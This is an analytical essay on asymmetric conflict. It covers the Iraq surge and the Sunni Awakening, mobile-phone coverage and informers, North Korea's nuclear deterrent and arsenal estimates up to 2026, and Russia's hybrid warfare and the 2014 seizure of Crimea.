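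The argument that the Awakening needed the surge rests on four earlier attempts by Sunni groups to change sides. In 2004 the Albu Nimr, a larger tribe than the one that later started the Awakening, offered its men as local police. The Americans assigned a dozen special forces soldiers to the tribe. Al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen, and the arrangement collapsed. In late 2005 seventeen tribal elders formed the Anbar People's Council, which included many disillusioned guerrillas. Al-Qaeda bombed a police station during a recruitment drive, killing 70 people, and then killed almost half the elders. The council broke up within weeks. Al-Qaeda also killed the founder of the later Awakening, Sheikh Sattar Albu Risha, in 2007, but by then American troops were living near his allies, and the movement survived.

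The extra troops probably mattered less than the methods. The surge increased American strength by only about a fifth, and the United States had 150,000 to 155,000 troops in Iraq during two of the failed attempts. Colonel Sean MacFarland, who protected Sattar's tribe in 2006, was already using methods like those of Petraeus before any reinforcements came. Biddle and colleagues also lean towards this view, but they can't separate the two effects because the troops and the methods arrived together almost everywhere.

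"Testing the Surge" examines whether the surge needed the Awakening, using 193,264 military reports of violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers. The interviews provided the month in which the Sons of Iraq started work in each of 38 areas. For each area, the paper measures how fast violence was changing in the three months before that date and the three months after, with each month's incidents expressed as a percentage of the area's worst month. If the surge was winning by itself, violence should already have been dropping fast before the local insurgents changed sides.

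Violence fell faster afterwards in 24 of the 38 areas. The average decline rose from 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points a month. At the slower rate, an area at its peak would have needed 40 months to become quiet, but the reinforcements were due to leave after about a year. American troops managed without the Sons of Iraq in some places, but only in numbers they could not have sustained across the country. Operations in one part of Diyala province took about 25,000 American troops and 50,000 Iraqis.

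Defeat in the surge does not seem to have caused the insurgents to switch sides, since violence in these areas still averaged 97 per cent of its late-2006 level when the Sons of Iraq formed. But Sunnis were losing Baghdad to the Shia militias, which would remain after the Americans left.

Once the Sunni insurgents had switched sides, they could tell the Americans who their former comrades were and where to find the safe houses and bombs. This made American firepower useful again. It also freed American units to deal with the Shia militias, whose supporters needed less protection as the Sunni threat receded. Sadr declared a ceasefire in August 2007.

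The numbers are not conclusive. Thirty-eight coin tosses, one for each area, would give 24 or more heads about one time in fourteen. A more serious problem is that most of the Sons of Iraq joined after April 2007, and the last surge brigades did not arrive until June. In many areas the "after" months therefore had more American troops as well as more Sons of Iraq, so some of the effect attributed to the Awakening may be due to the surge. The four failed attempts are stronger evidence for the case, and they do not depend on this comparison.

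Minkov and Tikuisis, in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*, used the same kind of incident reports and found that violence had generally peaked before the surge. The table is consistent with this, since civilian deaths were already slightly lower in May 2007 than in late 2006. But American deaths were still rising, and most of the fall in civilian deaths came later. Conditions may well have been improving before the reinforcements arrived, but not enough to end the war.

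The geography doesn't fit another explanation, that the violence fell because Sunnis and Shias had finished driving each other out of mixed neighbourhoods. Anbar was among the most violent provinces, although it was almost entirely Sunni and had no mixed neighbourhoods to clear. In Baghdad, the Shia militias cleared the mixed districts and then moved into the adjacent Sunni ones, and they still had plenty of the city left to attack when the violence fell.

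### Mobile phones and informers

Jacob Shapiro, who co-wrote the surge study, also studied a cheaper source of information, mobile phones. At the start of 2004, less than a tenth of Iraqis lived in areas with mobile phone coverage. Five years later one company, Zain, had more than 10 million subscribers. The insurgents welcomed this growth because they could use phones to organise attacks and set off bombs. They often attacked the water and electricity networks but spared the phone network, and in 2005 the head of Iraq's communications regulator said that insurgents were threatening companies for putting up masts too slowly.

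*Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann 2015) suggests that mobile phones might have hurt the insurgents. In its model of rebels, a government and civilians, the civilians dislike the violence but fear what the rebels will do to informers. They keep quiet until the violence gets bad enough, which limits how much violence the rebels can get away with. The limit drops if informing becomes safer or if the government's forces hurt fewer bystanders. Mobile phones make informing safer because a person can call in a tip from home, without being seen talking to a soldier.

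They compared attacks in 1,859 areas during the 120 days before and the 120 days after a new phone tower came on. Some towers brought a signal to places that had little or none, while others only added capacity where people already had one. The estimated effect of coverage is

(attacks after − attacks before, around towers with new coverage) − (attacks after − attacks before, around towers that added capacity).

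The subtraction addresses the objection that phone companies were simply good at predicting where violence was about to fall. If that were the whole explanation, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower.

New mobile phone coverage reduced attacks by about 40 per cent of their average level, but extra capacity had no such effect. The fall was clearest for roadside bombs, even though a phone signal gives bombers more ways to trigger them. Mortar attacks did not fall and may have risen. Insurgents can fire mortars from a distance, so perhaps they were avoiding places where people could now report them.

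Intelligence agencies' interception of phone calls could also have produced some of the decline. But intercepted calls mainly help to catch leaders who move around a region, so they should reduce violence across whole districts and do little in the few kilometres around one tower. Violence also fell around individual towers, and the district-level decline was largest in Sunni districts, where informing had been most dangerous. Both facts point to tips from residents. The evidence is indirect because the records of who told the Americans what are secret.

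Construction slowed in the most violent year, 2006–07, which might have distorted the comparison, but the result holds when Shapiro and Weidmann leave out the towers from that period. The effect across whole districts is smaller. A typical increase in the number of towers in a district was associated with about 10 per cent fewer attacks the next month, and the benefit faded after about two months.

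A tower cost between $50,000 and $200,000. Even at the higher price, the $6 billion that the bomb office had received by mid-2007 would have paid for 30,000 towers, about twelve times as many as Zain's records contain. Building that many would not have multiplied the result by twelve, because a second tower in the same place achieved nothing. Tips are also useless to a government that cannot act on them. Shapiro and Weidmann mention research from Africa in which new phone coverage was associated with slightly more conflict, and they suggest that weak governments may be the reason.

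In Afghanistan the Taliban took the opposite view of phones, blowing up towers and ordering companies to switch them off at night so that villagers could not call in tips. Shapiro and Siegel, in *Coordination and security*, explain the contrast by noting that a phone network makes it easier both for rebels to organise and for civilians to report them. If the Iraqi results are right, the Taliban judged how phones affected their own position better than the Iraqi insurgents did.

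### Who gained what

Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues judge in *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War*, a history the army commissioned, that by the end of 2008 the Americans and their new allies had subdued the Sunni insurgency and defeated the Shia militias across southern and central Iraq. The United States still withdrew under a 2008 agreement, which required its combat troops to leave the cities by June 2009 and the country by the end of 2011. The American and Iraqi governments failed to agree on a longer stay.

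Mack's argument about resolve partly explains this, since Americans had grown tired of the war and elected a president who promised to reduce their involvement in the Middle East. But Mack expected losses to sustain the pressure, and American losses were by then very low. The Iraqi government also had a say, and it became less willing to accept foreign troops as it grew more secure.

Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki then alienated the Sunnis whom the Americans had won over and weakened his own army in the process. Islamic State, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul in June 2014. American forces returned to Iraq less than three years after leaving.

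The Sunni nationalists had inflicted heavy losses on the United States and gained very little. They wanted the Americans out and their own power back, but ended up under a Shia-led government that many of them feared more than the Americans. A remnant of al-Qaeda in Iraq survived and later, as Islamic State, took much more territory than it had ever held before. Holding that territory gave American aircraft fixed positions to attack. The group lost Mosul in 2017 and its last village in Syria in 2019, and went back into hiding.

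The Shia parties did best among Iraqis because they gained control of the government. They owed this mostly to the American invasion and to elections in a country with a Shia majority, so their success is weak evidence that insurgency works. The American army's history of the war concludes that by 2018 Iran "appears to be the only victor", as Army Times reported in *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019). Iran had backed some of the Shia militias and never fought the American army in the open. The United States achieved one of its aims by removing Saddam, but it did not get the stable ally it had hoped for.

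In Afghanistan the weaker side won outright. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months at the end of 2001, and the leaders escaped to Pakistan. American ground forces could not follow them in strength without going to war with Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and whose roads they needed for supplies. The Taliban could therefore lose battles in Afghanistan for years, rest and recruit across the border, and come back. The American force grew to about 100,000 in 2010 and 2011, but Obama had already announced when it would start to leave. Afghanistan also had no equivalent of the Awakening. As Biddle and colleagues point out, the village police units that the Americans set up there were not made up of insurgents who had changed sides, so the Taliban did not lose men and secrets as al-Qaeda had in Iraq. In February 2020 the United States signed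 an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, with American troops still at the airport, after waiting almost twenty years and losing tens of thousands of fighters.

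## North Korea's nuclear weapons

An insurgency can begin only after the stronger army has invaded, which in Iraq was too late to save Saddam Hussein. A government that wants to stay in power has to prevent the invasion. North Korea has a large army, but most of its aircraft and ships are old, and the United States and South Korea would soon control its airspace in a war. Its leaders have therefore tried to deter an attack, at first with artillery and later with nuclear weapons.

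### Seoul and the crisis of 1994

In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, suspected North Korea of hiding plutonium. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which nearly every state without nuclear weapons promises not to build any. It suspended its withdrawal just before the required 90 days' notice ran out, but the dispute over inspections continued. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared to bomb the reactor complex at Yongbyon. An article in 19FortyFive, a defence website, lists 1994, 2003 and 2017 as the years when the United States came close to striking North Korea, and calls 1994 the best opportunity because the North had no nuclear weapons yet and the United States was not busy with another war.

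Destroying the reactor would have been easier than protecting Seoul from retaliation. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, and North Korea had guns and rocket launchers that could reach it. American aircraft could not have destroyed all of them before they fired. *Eight Lessons for North Korea’s Nuclear and Missile Forces*, published in March 2026 by 38 North, a website that specialises in the country, credits this threat to Seoul with dissuading Washington from attacking. The North's chemical weapons may have added to the threat.

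North Korea could not hit the United States itself. It threatened South Korea instead, so Washington could not start a war without accepting an attack on Seoul.

Diplomacy also gave President Clinton an alternative to the strike. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactors in return for fuel shipments and a promise of new reactors less suited to making bombs. Because the talks succeeded, nobody can know whether the threat to Seoul alone would have prevented the strike.

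### From the treaty to the constitution

The deal collapsed in October 2002, when American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret nuclear programme. Washington and its allies stopped supplying fuel. North Korea expelled the UN's monitors, prepared to restart its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. It insisted that the withdrawal took effect at once because it had already served nearly all of its notice period in 1993. According to Fox News, members of the UN Security Council expressed concern in April, but the Council did not condemn the North, a step China and Russia opposed.

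On 6 April 2003, after American troops had entered Baghdad, the North Korean foreign ministry issued a statement about Iraq, reproduced in Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* (2003). The ministry argued that "disarming through inspection does not help avert a war but rather sparks it", and that only a "physical deterrent force" able to defeat any attack could keep a country safe. In May the state news agency repeated the argument in a long report, KCNA (2003), which called it "the bloody lesson of the war in Iraq".

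The argument has some merit, because UN inspectors were working in Iraq until days before the invasion, and Iraq turned out to have no nuclear weapons. But the Iraq war cannot explain why North Korea started its programme, because the programme began long before the war. American officials already believed the North had one or two bombs when the war began.

The statements also left it unclear what the "deterrent force" was. Nautilus Institute thought the phrase might refer to the army, to nuclear weapons or to both, and the May report even described North Korea as a non-nuclear state. The two documents also differed on what the United States could offer instead. The foreign ministry dismissed a non-aggression treaty as useless, but five weeks later KCNA presented one as the solution North Korea had been asking for.

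Joel Wit, a former State Department official, argued to NPR's Anthony Kuhn that North Korea would have preferred a deal with Washington to building the bomb (*North Korea is relieved its nuclear weapons have prevented a fate like Iran's*, 2026). The 1994 nuclear freeze supports his view, though the North's secret programme suggests it was pursuing both at once.

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and its sixth in September 2017. In 2017 it also tested its first intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach the American mainland. President Trump and Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, traded threats that year, then met in 2018 and 2019 without agreeing on disarmament.

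A 2022 law addressed a different danger, a "decapitation" strike that kills the leaders before they can order retaliation. Choi Yonghwan, a South Korean researcher, told Kuhn that under the law North Korea would automatically retaliate with all its nuclear weapons if its top leadership were killed. The defence analyst Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, describes a looser condition, in which the weapons would launch as soon as an attack endangered command and control. The looser condition deters more because even a failed attack could trigger a launch, but it also makes a false alarm more dangerous.

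North Korea's parliament wrote the provision into the constitution in March 2026. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) reports that the revised constitution also calls the country a "responsible nuclear weapons state". Han interprets the change as a signal that North Korea will not give up its arsenal in negotiations.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 23 March Kim told parliament that the nation's dignity and interests "can only be guaranteed by the strongest of power," DW reported, and he again refused to trade disarmament for security guarantees. His argument repeated that of 2003, except that he now said openly that he meant nuclear weapons.

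Kim did not rule out better relations with Washington. According to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026), he accused the United States of "state terrorism and aggression" but did not name Trump and said he was ready for either confrontation or coexistence.

### How many weapons

Officials rarely give a number for North Korea's arsenal, but in August 2026 two of them did so within a day of each other.

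| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), June 2026 | About 60, plus material for at least 30 more | Assembled warheads, with unused material separate |
| Han, July 2026 | 60–100 | Weapons |
| President Trump, 19 August 2026 | 57 | "Very powerful" weapons, with no source |
| Ahn Gyu-back, South Korean defence minister, 20 August 2026 | 80–120 | Weapons, from a private institute |

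The Korea Times' *Trump says N. Korea has 57 nuclear weapons, plans to meet Kim* (2026) gives the first and third figures. Its *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026) gives Ahn's figure and reports that he later stressed it was not an official military assessment.

Nobody outside North Korea can count the warheads, which are small and easy to hide, so analysts estimate how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium the country has made and divide by the amount each weapon needs. Both numbers are uncertain. A working reactor gives off heat that satellites can see, but a uranium enrichment plant looks much like any other factory, and North Korea may have some that nobody has found. The amount per weapon depends on the design, which is one reason Han's estimate of yearly production ranges from 7 to 18 weapons.

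Estimates also differ in whether they count finished warheads or all the warheads that the material would allow. Trump's 57 is close to SIPRI's count of 60 assembled warheads. Adding the 30 more that SIPRI thinks the material would allow gives at least 90, which is within Ahn's range. Trump and Ahn may therefore disagree less than it seems, though neither explained what he was counting.

The arsenal is growing by all of these estimates. At Han's rates, 60 weapons in 2026 would become roughly 120 to 220 by 2035. Satellite images suggest that North Korea intends to expand it faster, as Zwirko (2026) reported in *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex*. Work on the new building, next to the main reactor, began around the time Kim called for more nuclear material.

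### Why a small arsenal can deter

The United States has thousands of nuclear weapons, and North Korea could not win a nuclear war against it. But to deter an attack, North Korea only has to make an American president doubt that a counterforce strike would destroy all of North Korea's nuclear weapons.

Suppose North Korea has N launchers, and an attack destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

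1 − p^N.

| Launchers (N) | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% | 63% |

An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers would still very likely miss at least one. At 99 per cent, far better than any air force has managed against mobile missiles, the chance that at least one survives is about two in five. To have a nine-in-ten chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one.

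A surviving launcher still has to fire a missile that works and gets past the defences. If half of the surviving launchers do so, the chance that at least one warhead reaches its target falls from 92 to 72 per cent at p = 0.95, and from 39 to 22 per cent at p = 0.99. Missile defence therefore helps an attacker most when its first strike has already been very effective. A president might accept a 22 per cent risk of losing a city if a North Korean attack seemed certain anyway, but would be unlikely to accept it to remove a threat that had been stable for years.

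A reasonable guess is that North Korea's whole nuclear force has 50 launchers, about one per weapon, though they do not all threaten the same places. Van Diepen (2026), in *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?*, credits North Korea with at least 10 ICBMs and a similar number of intermediate-range missiles. The country also has more than 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

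If North Korea has only ten ICBMs, the top row of the table applies to the missiles that can reach American cities, and an attack with p = 0.95 would more likely than not destroy all of them. Kim is much better protected by his ability to strike South Korea, Japan and the American bases there. In that respect his position resembles North Korea's in 1994, except that he now has nuclear warheads as well as artillery.

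Sundarji's advice about small arsenals was that a state needs no more weapons once it has enough. In the formula, "enough" depends on p. If American forces get better at finding launchers, North Korea needs more launchers to keep the same chance of retaliating.

### When the launchers fail together

The formula assumes that each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others, which would not be true in a real attack. If the 50 launchers were in five tunnel complexes, and each complex had a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed with everything inside, the attacker would need five successes instead of 50. The chance that any launcher survives would then drop from 92 per cent to 23 per cent.

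Loss of command would be worse, because it could disable launchers that no bomb had touched. If there is a one-in-five chance that an attack leaves no one able to give the order to fire, then the chance of retaliation is

0.8 × (1 − p^N),

or about 74 per cent with 50 launchers and p = 0.95. Building more launchers cannot push it above 80 per cent. A new way of tracking launchers, such as the AI-assisted searches that worry some analysts, would also affect all of them at once.

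North Korea is unusually vulnerable to a loss of command. Levkowitz (2026) points out that control is centralised under Kim, that he might see sharing it as a threat to himself, and that the country's institutions are not built to choose another leader. The 2022 law is meant to solve this problem through automatic retaliation, which would not need Kim's order. It would work only if officers below Kim could launch without him, and a ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to let them. Outsiders do not know what arrangement he has made, which helps him because American planners cannot assume that the law is a bluff.

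Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. If American forces use the same sensor against every launcher, a decoy that fools it will let many launchers survive instead of one or two.

### Weaknesses that the Iran war exposed

North Korea still relies almost entirely on missiles carried by trucks. It has put nuclear cruise missiles on ships since 2023 and gave its air force a nuclear role in November 2025. Van Diepen expects the ships and aircraft to stay minor parts of the force, and thinks a submarine force able to threaten the American mainland is probably years away. He considers the truck launchers highly survivable once they disperse into the countryside, so they are most vulnerable before they leave their bases.

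38 North looked at the first weeks of the Iran war for problems that would also affect the North.

| Weak point | What happened in Iran | How North Korea could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Air strikes killed senior leaders | Prepare units to fight without headquarters |
| Mobile launchers | The US and Israel claim to have destroyed hundreds | More launchers and decoys, many small bunkers, earlier dispersal |
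| Airspace | Attackers flew fairly freely, with very low losses | Attack airbases, jam guided weapons, hide or harden targets |
| Allied missile defences | American and Israeli interceptors worked well | Fire many missiles together, fly them low, attack radars |

North Korea also expects to need more conventional missiles and drones, which modern wars consume quickly. Building up its own stocks competes with supplying Russia.

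Iran's launcher losses are hard to interpret because outsiders do not know how many launchers were hidden in the field when the attacks began. KEI's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* draws a more encouraging lesson for Kim, because Iran had dispersed its launchers and depots well enough to deny the attackers "a clean sweep". Both accounts can be right, since destroying most of an enemy's launchers is a great success if their missiles carry ordinary explosives, but if the missiles are nuclear, the few launchers that survive may make the attack a disaster.

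The responses in the table have their own dangers. The United States spent about a month gathering ships and aircraft before it attacked Iran, and 38 North expects it would need a similar build-up against North Korea. That would warn Kim and give him a reason to send his launchers into the field early. Washington might see that as preparation for an attack. Kim might also decide to strike before the build-up was complete, while he still had everything he feared losing. For similar reasons, KEI suggests that the war with Iran may lead North Korea to use nuclear weapons sooner in a conflict.

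### Can the United States still threaten to end the regime?

Deterrence in Korea works in both directions. The United States and South Korea have declared that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South "will result in the end of that regime." The threat is meant to stop Kim from using nuclear weapons to win a war he started.

Bennett thinks the Iran war has weakened the American threat to end Kim's regime. The United States hit about 1,000 targets on the first day, and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. Both had extraordinarily good intelligence on where Iran's leaders were and killed many of them, but the structure of government survived. American intelligence on Kim's whereabouts will almost certainly never be that good. If the United States could not end the Iranian regime under those conditions, Kim may doubt that it could end his.

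The comparison with Iran understates what Kim would face, though it is a fair warning about air strikes on leaders. The attack on Iran used conventional weapons, and Iran had not just destroyed an allied city. After a nuclear attack on Seoul, an American president could respond with nuclear weapons and would probably accept much heavier losses to finish the war. Khamenei also died even though Iran's government survived, and Kim presumably cares about his own survival as well as his regime's.

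Levkowitz's point about succession also counts against Bennett's argument. North Korea might not be able to replace Kim as Iran replaced its leaders. Kim would be harder to find than Iran's leader, but his death would do more damage to the state. He therefore has reason to fear a decapitation strike even if Washington has little confidence that it could carry one out.

### Other reasons for American restraint

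Many analysts see a simple contrast between Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and was attacked, and North Korea, which has them and was not. Before the 2026 war, the MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* argued that the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 vindicated North Korea's approach. Iran had stopped just short of building a bomb, hoping that the ability to build one would protect it, while North Korea mostly pressed ahead.

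North Korea's own history makes the contrast less convincing. The United States did not attack it in 1994, when it had no bomb, or in 2003, when it had one or two at most and had tested none. Something other than nuclear weapons must have protected it in those years, probably its threat to Seoul. Iran could not simply have copied North Korea's persistence, because it never had a comparable threat to deter its enemies while it built the weapons.

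North Korea still has its artillery at the border, and South Korea's defence ministry reported in August 2026 that the North had moved new rocket launchers, guns and tactical missiles there. South Korea would suffer most in a war, and 19FortyFive notes that it has always insisted that Washington obtain its consent first. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute says the South has "zero appetite for war" and contrasts it with Israel. RSIS (2026) adds that no country with Israel's influence in Washington, and no powerful American lobby, is pressing for regime change in Pyongyang. It also mentions Trump's efforts to stay on good terms with Kim.

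China is another reason for caution. It has had a defence treaty with North Korea since 1961 and fought the United States in the Korean War. An invasion that brought American troops close to the Chinese border could start a much larger war, whatever happened to Kim's missiles. North Korea has also had a defence pact with Russia since 2024.

In 2003 the United States was also busy with the war in Iraq. In 2017 the nuclear programme itself brought the two countries close to war. According to the Toda essay, Kim's growing arsenal got Trump's attention. Wit reports that past American presidents considered decapitation strikes but dropped the idea because of the risk of nuclear or conventional war, though it is unclear from his account which risk mattered more.

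The weapons probably strengthen North Korea's deterrent. Its artillery can hit Seoul but not Tokyo or Guam, and a US president willing to risk the shelling of South Korea might not risk a nuclear explosion there. The weapons' main value to Kim may be as insurance in case the other restraints weaken, for instance if a future South Korean government became willing to fight. But American restraint so far is weak evidence of how well a small arsenal would protect a country that had no city like Seoul within artillery range and no neighbour like China.

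### The price, and what the weapons cannot obtain

North Korea gave up a good deal for its arsenal, including the fuel and new reactors that the Agreed Framework had promised. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them over the next eleven years. By the end of 2017, the sanctions limited oil imports and banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, which had earned the country much of its foreign currency. North Korea publishes too few figures for anyone to calculate the total cost. Its 2026 budget assigns 15.8 per cent of spending to defence, according to official figures reported by DW.

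The pressure has eased recently, which Bloomberg Opinion (2026) attributes to closer ties with Russia and China. North Korea earned part of Russia's friendship by sending troops to fight Ukraine, and many died in Russia's Kursk region. Kim made his first state visit to China in the week of 3 December 2026, six days after inspecting nuclear facilities (O'Carroll, 2026, *In China, Kim Jong Un showed he can strengthen ties*). North Korea can evidently now build up its nuclear arsenal without losing the support of its two patrons, although this is due more to Russia's need for shells and soldiers than to the weapons.

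Kim has also had some success with Washington. In August 2026 Trump cut short military exercises with South Korea, which he called "totally inappropriate and hostile", and said he would meet Kim later in the year. Kim ignored an offer to meet during Trump's visit to Asia in November and called for more nuclear weapons days later, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). Wit considers Kim the clear winner of the past decade of relations with the United States.

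But Kim has not been able to use the weapons to win a settlement. In 2019 he offered to close Yongbyon in return for relief from most sanctions, and Trump refused. South Korea and the United States do not recognise the North as a nuclear power. "We can never officially acknowledge that," Ahn told the South Korean parliament. The weapons have not brought unification any closer either. North Korean articles from 2003 in the Nautilus collection still described unification as a supreme task, but in a March 2026 speech Kim indicated that he would soon designate South Korea the "most hostile state", according to Dawn's *North Korea’s Kim vows ‘irreversible’ nuclear status, warns Seoul of ‘merciless’ response* (2026).

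Nuclear threats work better for keeping something than for taking it. If an American army were advancing on Pyongyang, Kim would have little to lose, so a threat to fire would be easy to believe. If he demanded a South Korean island and threatened to destroy Seoul unless he got it, the threat would be harder to believe, because carrying it out would start the war he built the weapons to prevent.

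Han is less reassured, arguing that North Korea now wants its arsenal for coercion, not just survival. Its long-range missiles would make Washington hesitate to intervene, while its short-range ones put pressure on the South. Its forces already practise nuclear strikes on South Korean ports and airbases. In November 2026 Kim called for wider deployment of these short-range weapons, according to The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea's Kim calls for wider deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*. In the twenty years since its first test, North Korea has not used its arsenal to take territory.

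## Russia's hybrid and political warfare

In 2014 Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in under a month with hardly a shot fired. It was far stronger than Ukraine but much weaker in conventional forces than NATO's members combined, so it kept the alliance out by making its actions deniable and finishing quickly. Since 2022 it has used deniable sabotage against the European states that arm Ukraine and tried to influence elections abroad. The deniable operations are examples of the fourth of the five routes, staying below the threshold of open war, and the attempts to influence elections are examples of the fifth, working on the opponent's politics.

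### Two American terms

George Kennan (1948), in *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum*, defined political warfare as the use of "all the means at a nation's command, short of war". Kennan, who directed policy planning at the US State Department, wanted the United States to organise for it. The open means he listed included alliances and the Marshall Plan, the US programme to rebuild western Europe. The covert ones included secret support for friendly groups abroad, propaganda with a hidden source, and help for resistance movements in hostile states. The US National Archives hold the memorandum among the papers of the 1948 directive that gave the CIA a covert action office.

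A definition that includes the Marshall Plan covers most of foreign policy, and writers now usually use the term more narrowly.

Frank Hoffman, a former US Marine officer, popularised "hybrid war" with a 2007 monograph, *Conflict in the 21st Century*. Small Wars Journal's *Are We Ready for Hybrid Wars?* (2008) summarises the idea as traditional warfare mixed with terrorism and insurgency. Hoffman's main example was Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that fought Israel in 2006 with village fighters who also had anti-tank and anti-ship missiles. In later testimony to Congress, Hoffman (2013) put more emphasis on the same opponent using all these methods at once and planning them together.

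Hoffman used "hybrid warfare" to describe very violent wars. After 2014, officials applied the term to Crimea, where there was almost no fighting, and then to hacking, rumours and damaged cables in countries at peace. Kennan's term, "political warfare", fits much of this better.

### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

Many people in the West came to believe that Russia had a written plan for this kind of warfare. In February 2013 the Russian newspaper *Military-Industrial Courier* reprinted a speech by General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, about how wars were changing. He discussed the Arab uprisings of 2011 and argued that non-military means could sometimes achieve more than weapons. Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russia, posted a translation on his blog in July 2014. Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018) quotes Galeotti's explanation that he was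 "looking for a snappy title" and chose "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine'". Russia had taken Crimea a few months before he posted it, so the 2013 speech looked like the plan behind it.

Galeotti (2018) withdrew the term "Gerasimov doctrine" in an essay for *Foreign Policy*, writing that the doctrine "doesn't exist" and that he had created the term, to his "immense chagrin". Gerasimov had mainly been describing what Russian officers thought the West was doing to other countries. Riddle's *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine* adds that Gerasimov represents Russian military officialdom and did not write its main ideas. The label was added abroad and made his description look like a plan, as the English subtitle of *Unrestricted Warfare* had done for that book.

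The Carnegie Endowment (2019) gives the idea a smaller role, as an operational concept serving an older policy. That policy came from Yevgeny Primakov, Russia's foreign minister and then prime minister in the late 1990s. He wanted several great powers to manage the world together, with Russia holding a veto. He also wanted Russia to dominate the former Soviet states and stop NATO from expanding. Carnegie warns that talk of hybrid warfare hides how much these methods depend on ordinary military power, and the events in Crimea support this warning.

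### Crimea in February and March 2014

Protesters drove President Viktor Yanukovych out of Kyiv on the night of 21 February 2014. He had rejected an agreement with the European Union in favour of closer ties with Russia. President Vladimir Putin later said that at the end of an all-night meeting on 22–23 February he told his security chiefs to start work on returning Crimea to Russia.

| Date | What happened |
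|---|---|
| 23 February | A rally in Sevastopol, the base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, chooses a Russian citizen as mayor |
| 26 February | Rival crowds clash outside Crimea's parliament in Simferopol, and two people die. Russia announces a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops, some of them near Ukraine |
| 27 February | Before dawn, masked soldiers without insignia occupy the parliament. With gunmen in the building, deputies make Sergei Aksyonov prime minister and call a referendum on autonomy for 25 May. Pro-Russian riot police block the roads to the mainland |
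| 28 February | Unmarked troops take Simferopol airport and begin to surround Ukrainian bases |
| 1 March | Aksyonov asks Putin for help. Russia's upper house authorises the use of force in Ukraine |
| 2 March | The head of Ukraine's navy, appointed the day before, changes sides |
| 4 March | Putin tells reporters that the armed men are local self-defence units |
| 6 March | Crimea's parliament votes to join Russia and moves the referendum to 16 March |
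| 16 March | Officials announce a 97 per cent vote for joining Russia, on a turnout of 83 per cent |
| 18 March | Putin signs a treaty of annexation. A gunman kills a Ukrainian soldier at a base in Simferopol |
| 24 March | Kyiv orders its remaining troops to leave Crimea |

Local politicians gave the takeover a legal appearance. Aksyonov's party had won about 4 per cent of the vote in the previous regional election, but once he was prime minister Russia could say it was answering a request from Crimea's own government. Voters in the referendum could choose to join Russia or to restore a 1992 constitution that gave Crimea wide autonomy, but not to leave things as they were. Leaders of the Crimean Tatars, a Muslim minority, called for a boycott, and the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11 to declare the referendum invalid.

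Putin admitted on 17 April that Russian soldiers had backed the self-defence units. Few foreign governments had believed his earlier denial, but Ukrainian sentries had to decide whether to shoot at men who might be Russian soldiers or local volunteers, often with civilians nearby. Nearly all the sentries held their fire.

### Why neither Ukraine nor NATO fought

Ukraine's new cabinet took office on 27 February, the day the soldiers occupied Crimea's parliament. The next day, the acting defence minister told the security council that Ukraine could assemble only about 5,000 combat-ready troops. Russia had far more troops exercising near the border, and its upper house would soon authorise their use anywhere in Ukraine. Ukrainian leaders also remembered Georgia, which attacked a breakaway region in 2008 and gave Russia a reason to invade. Western governments urged Kyiv not to be provoked. Many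 of the Ukrainian servicemen in Crimea had grown up there, and most stayed behind when their units left.

NATO had no duty to defend Ukraine, which was not a member. In 1994 the United States, Britain and Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders when it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, but none had promised to fight for it. Intervention would have risked war with a nuclear-armed Russia over territory it already held by the time Western governments agreed on a response. The United States and the European Union began with sanctions on individuals and suspended Russia from the G8 group of large economies.

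Russia had advantages in Crimea that it had almost nowhere else. A treaty let it keep up to 25,000 troops at its naval bases there, so it had a force in place and could bring in more under cover of normal traffic. A few men could close the narrow land routes from the mainland. Ethnic Russians made up 58 per cent of the population in the 2001 census. Ukraine had also just lost its government when Russia moved in.

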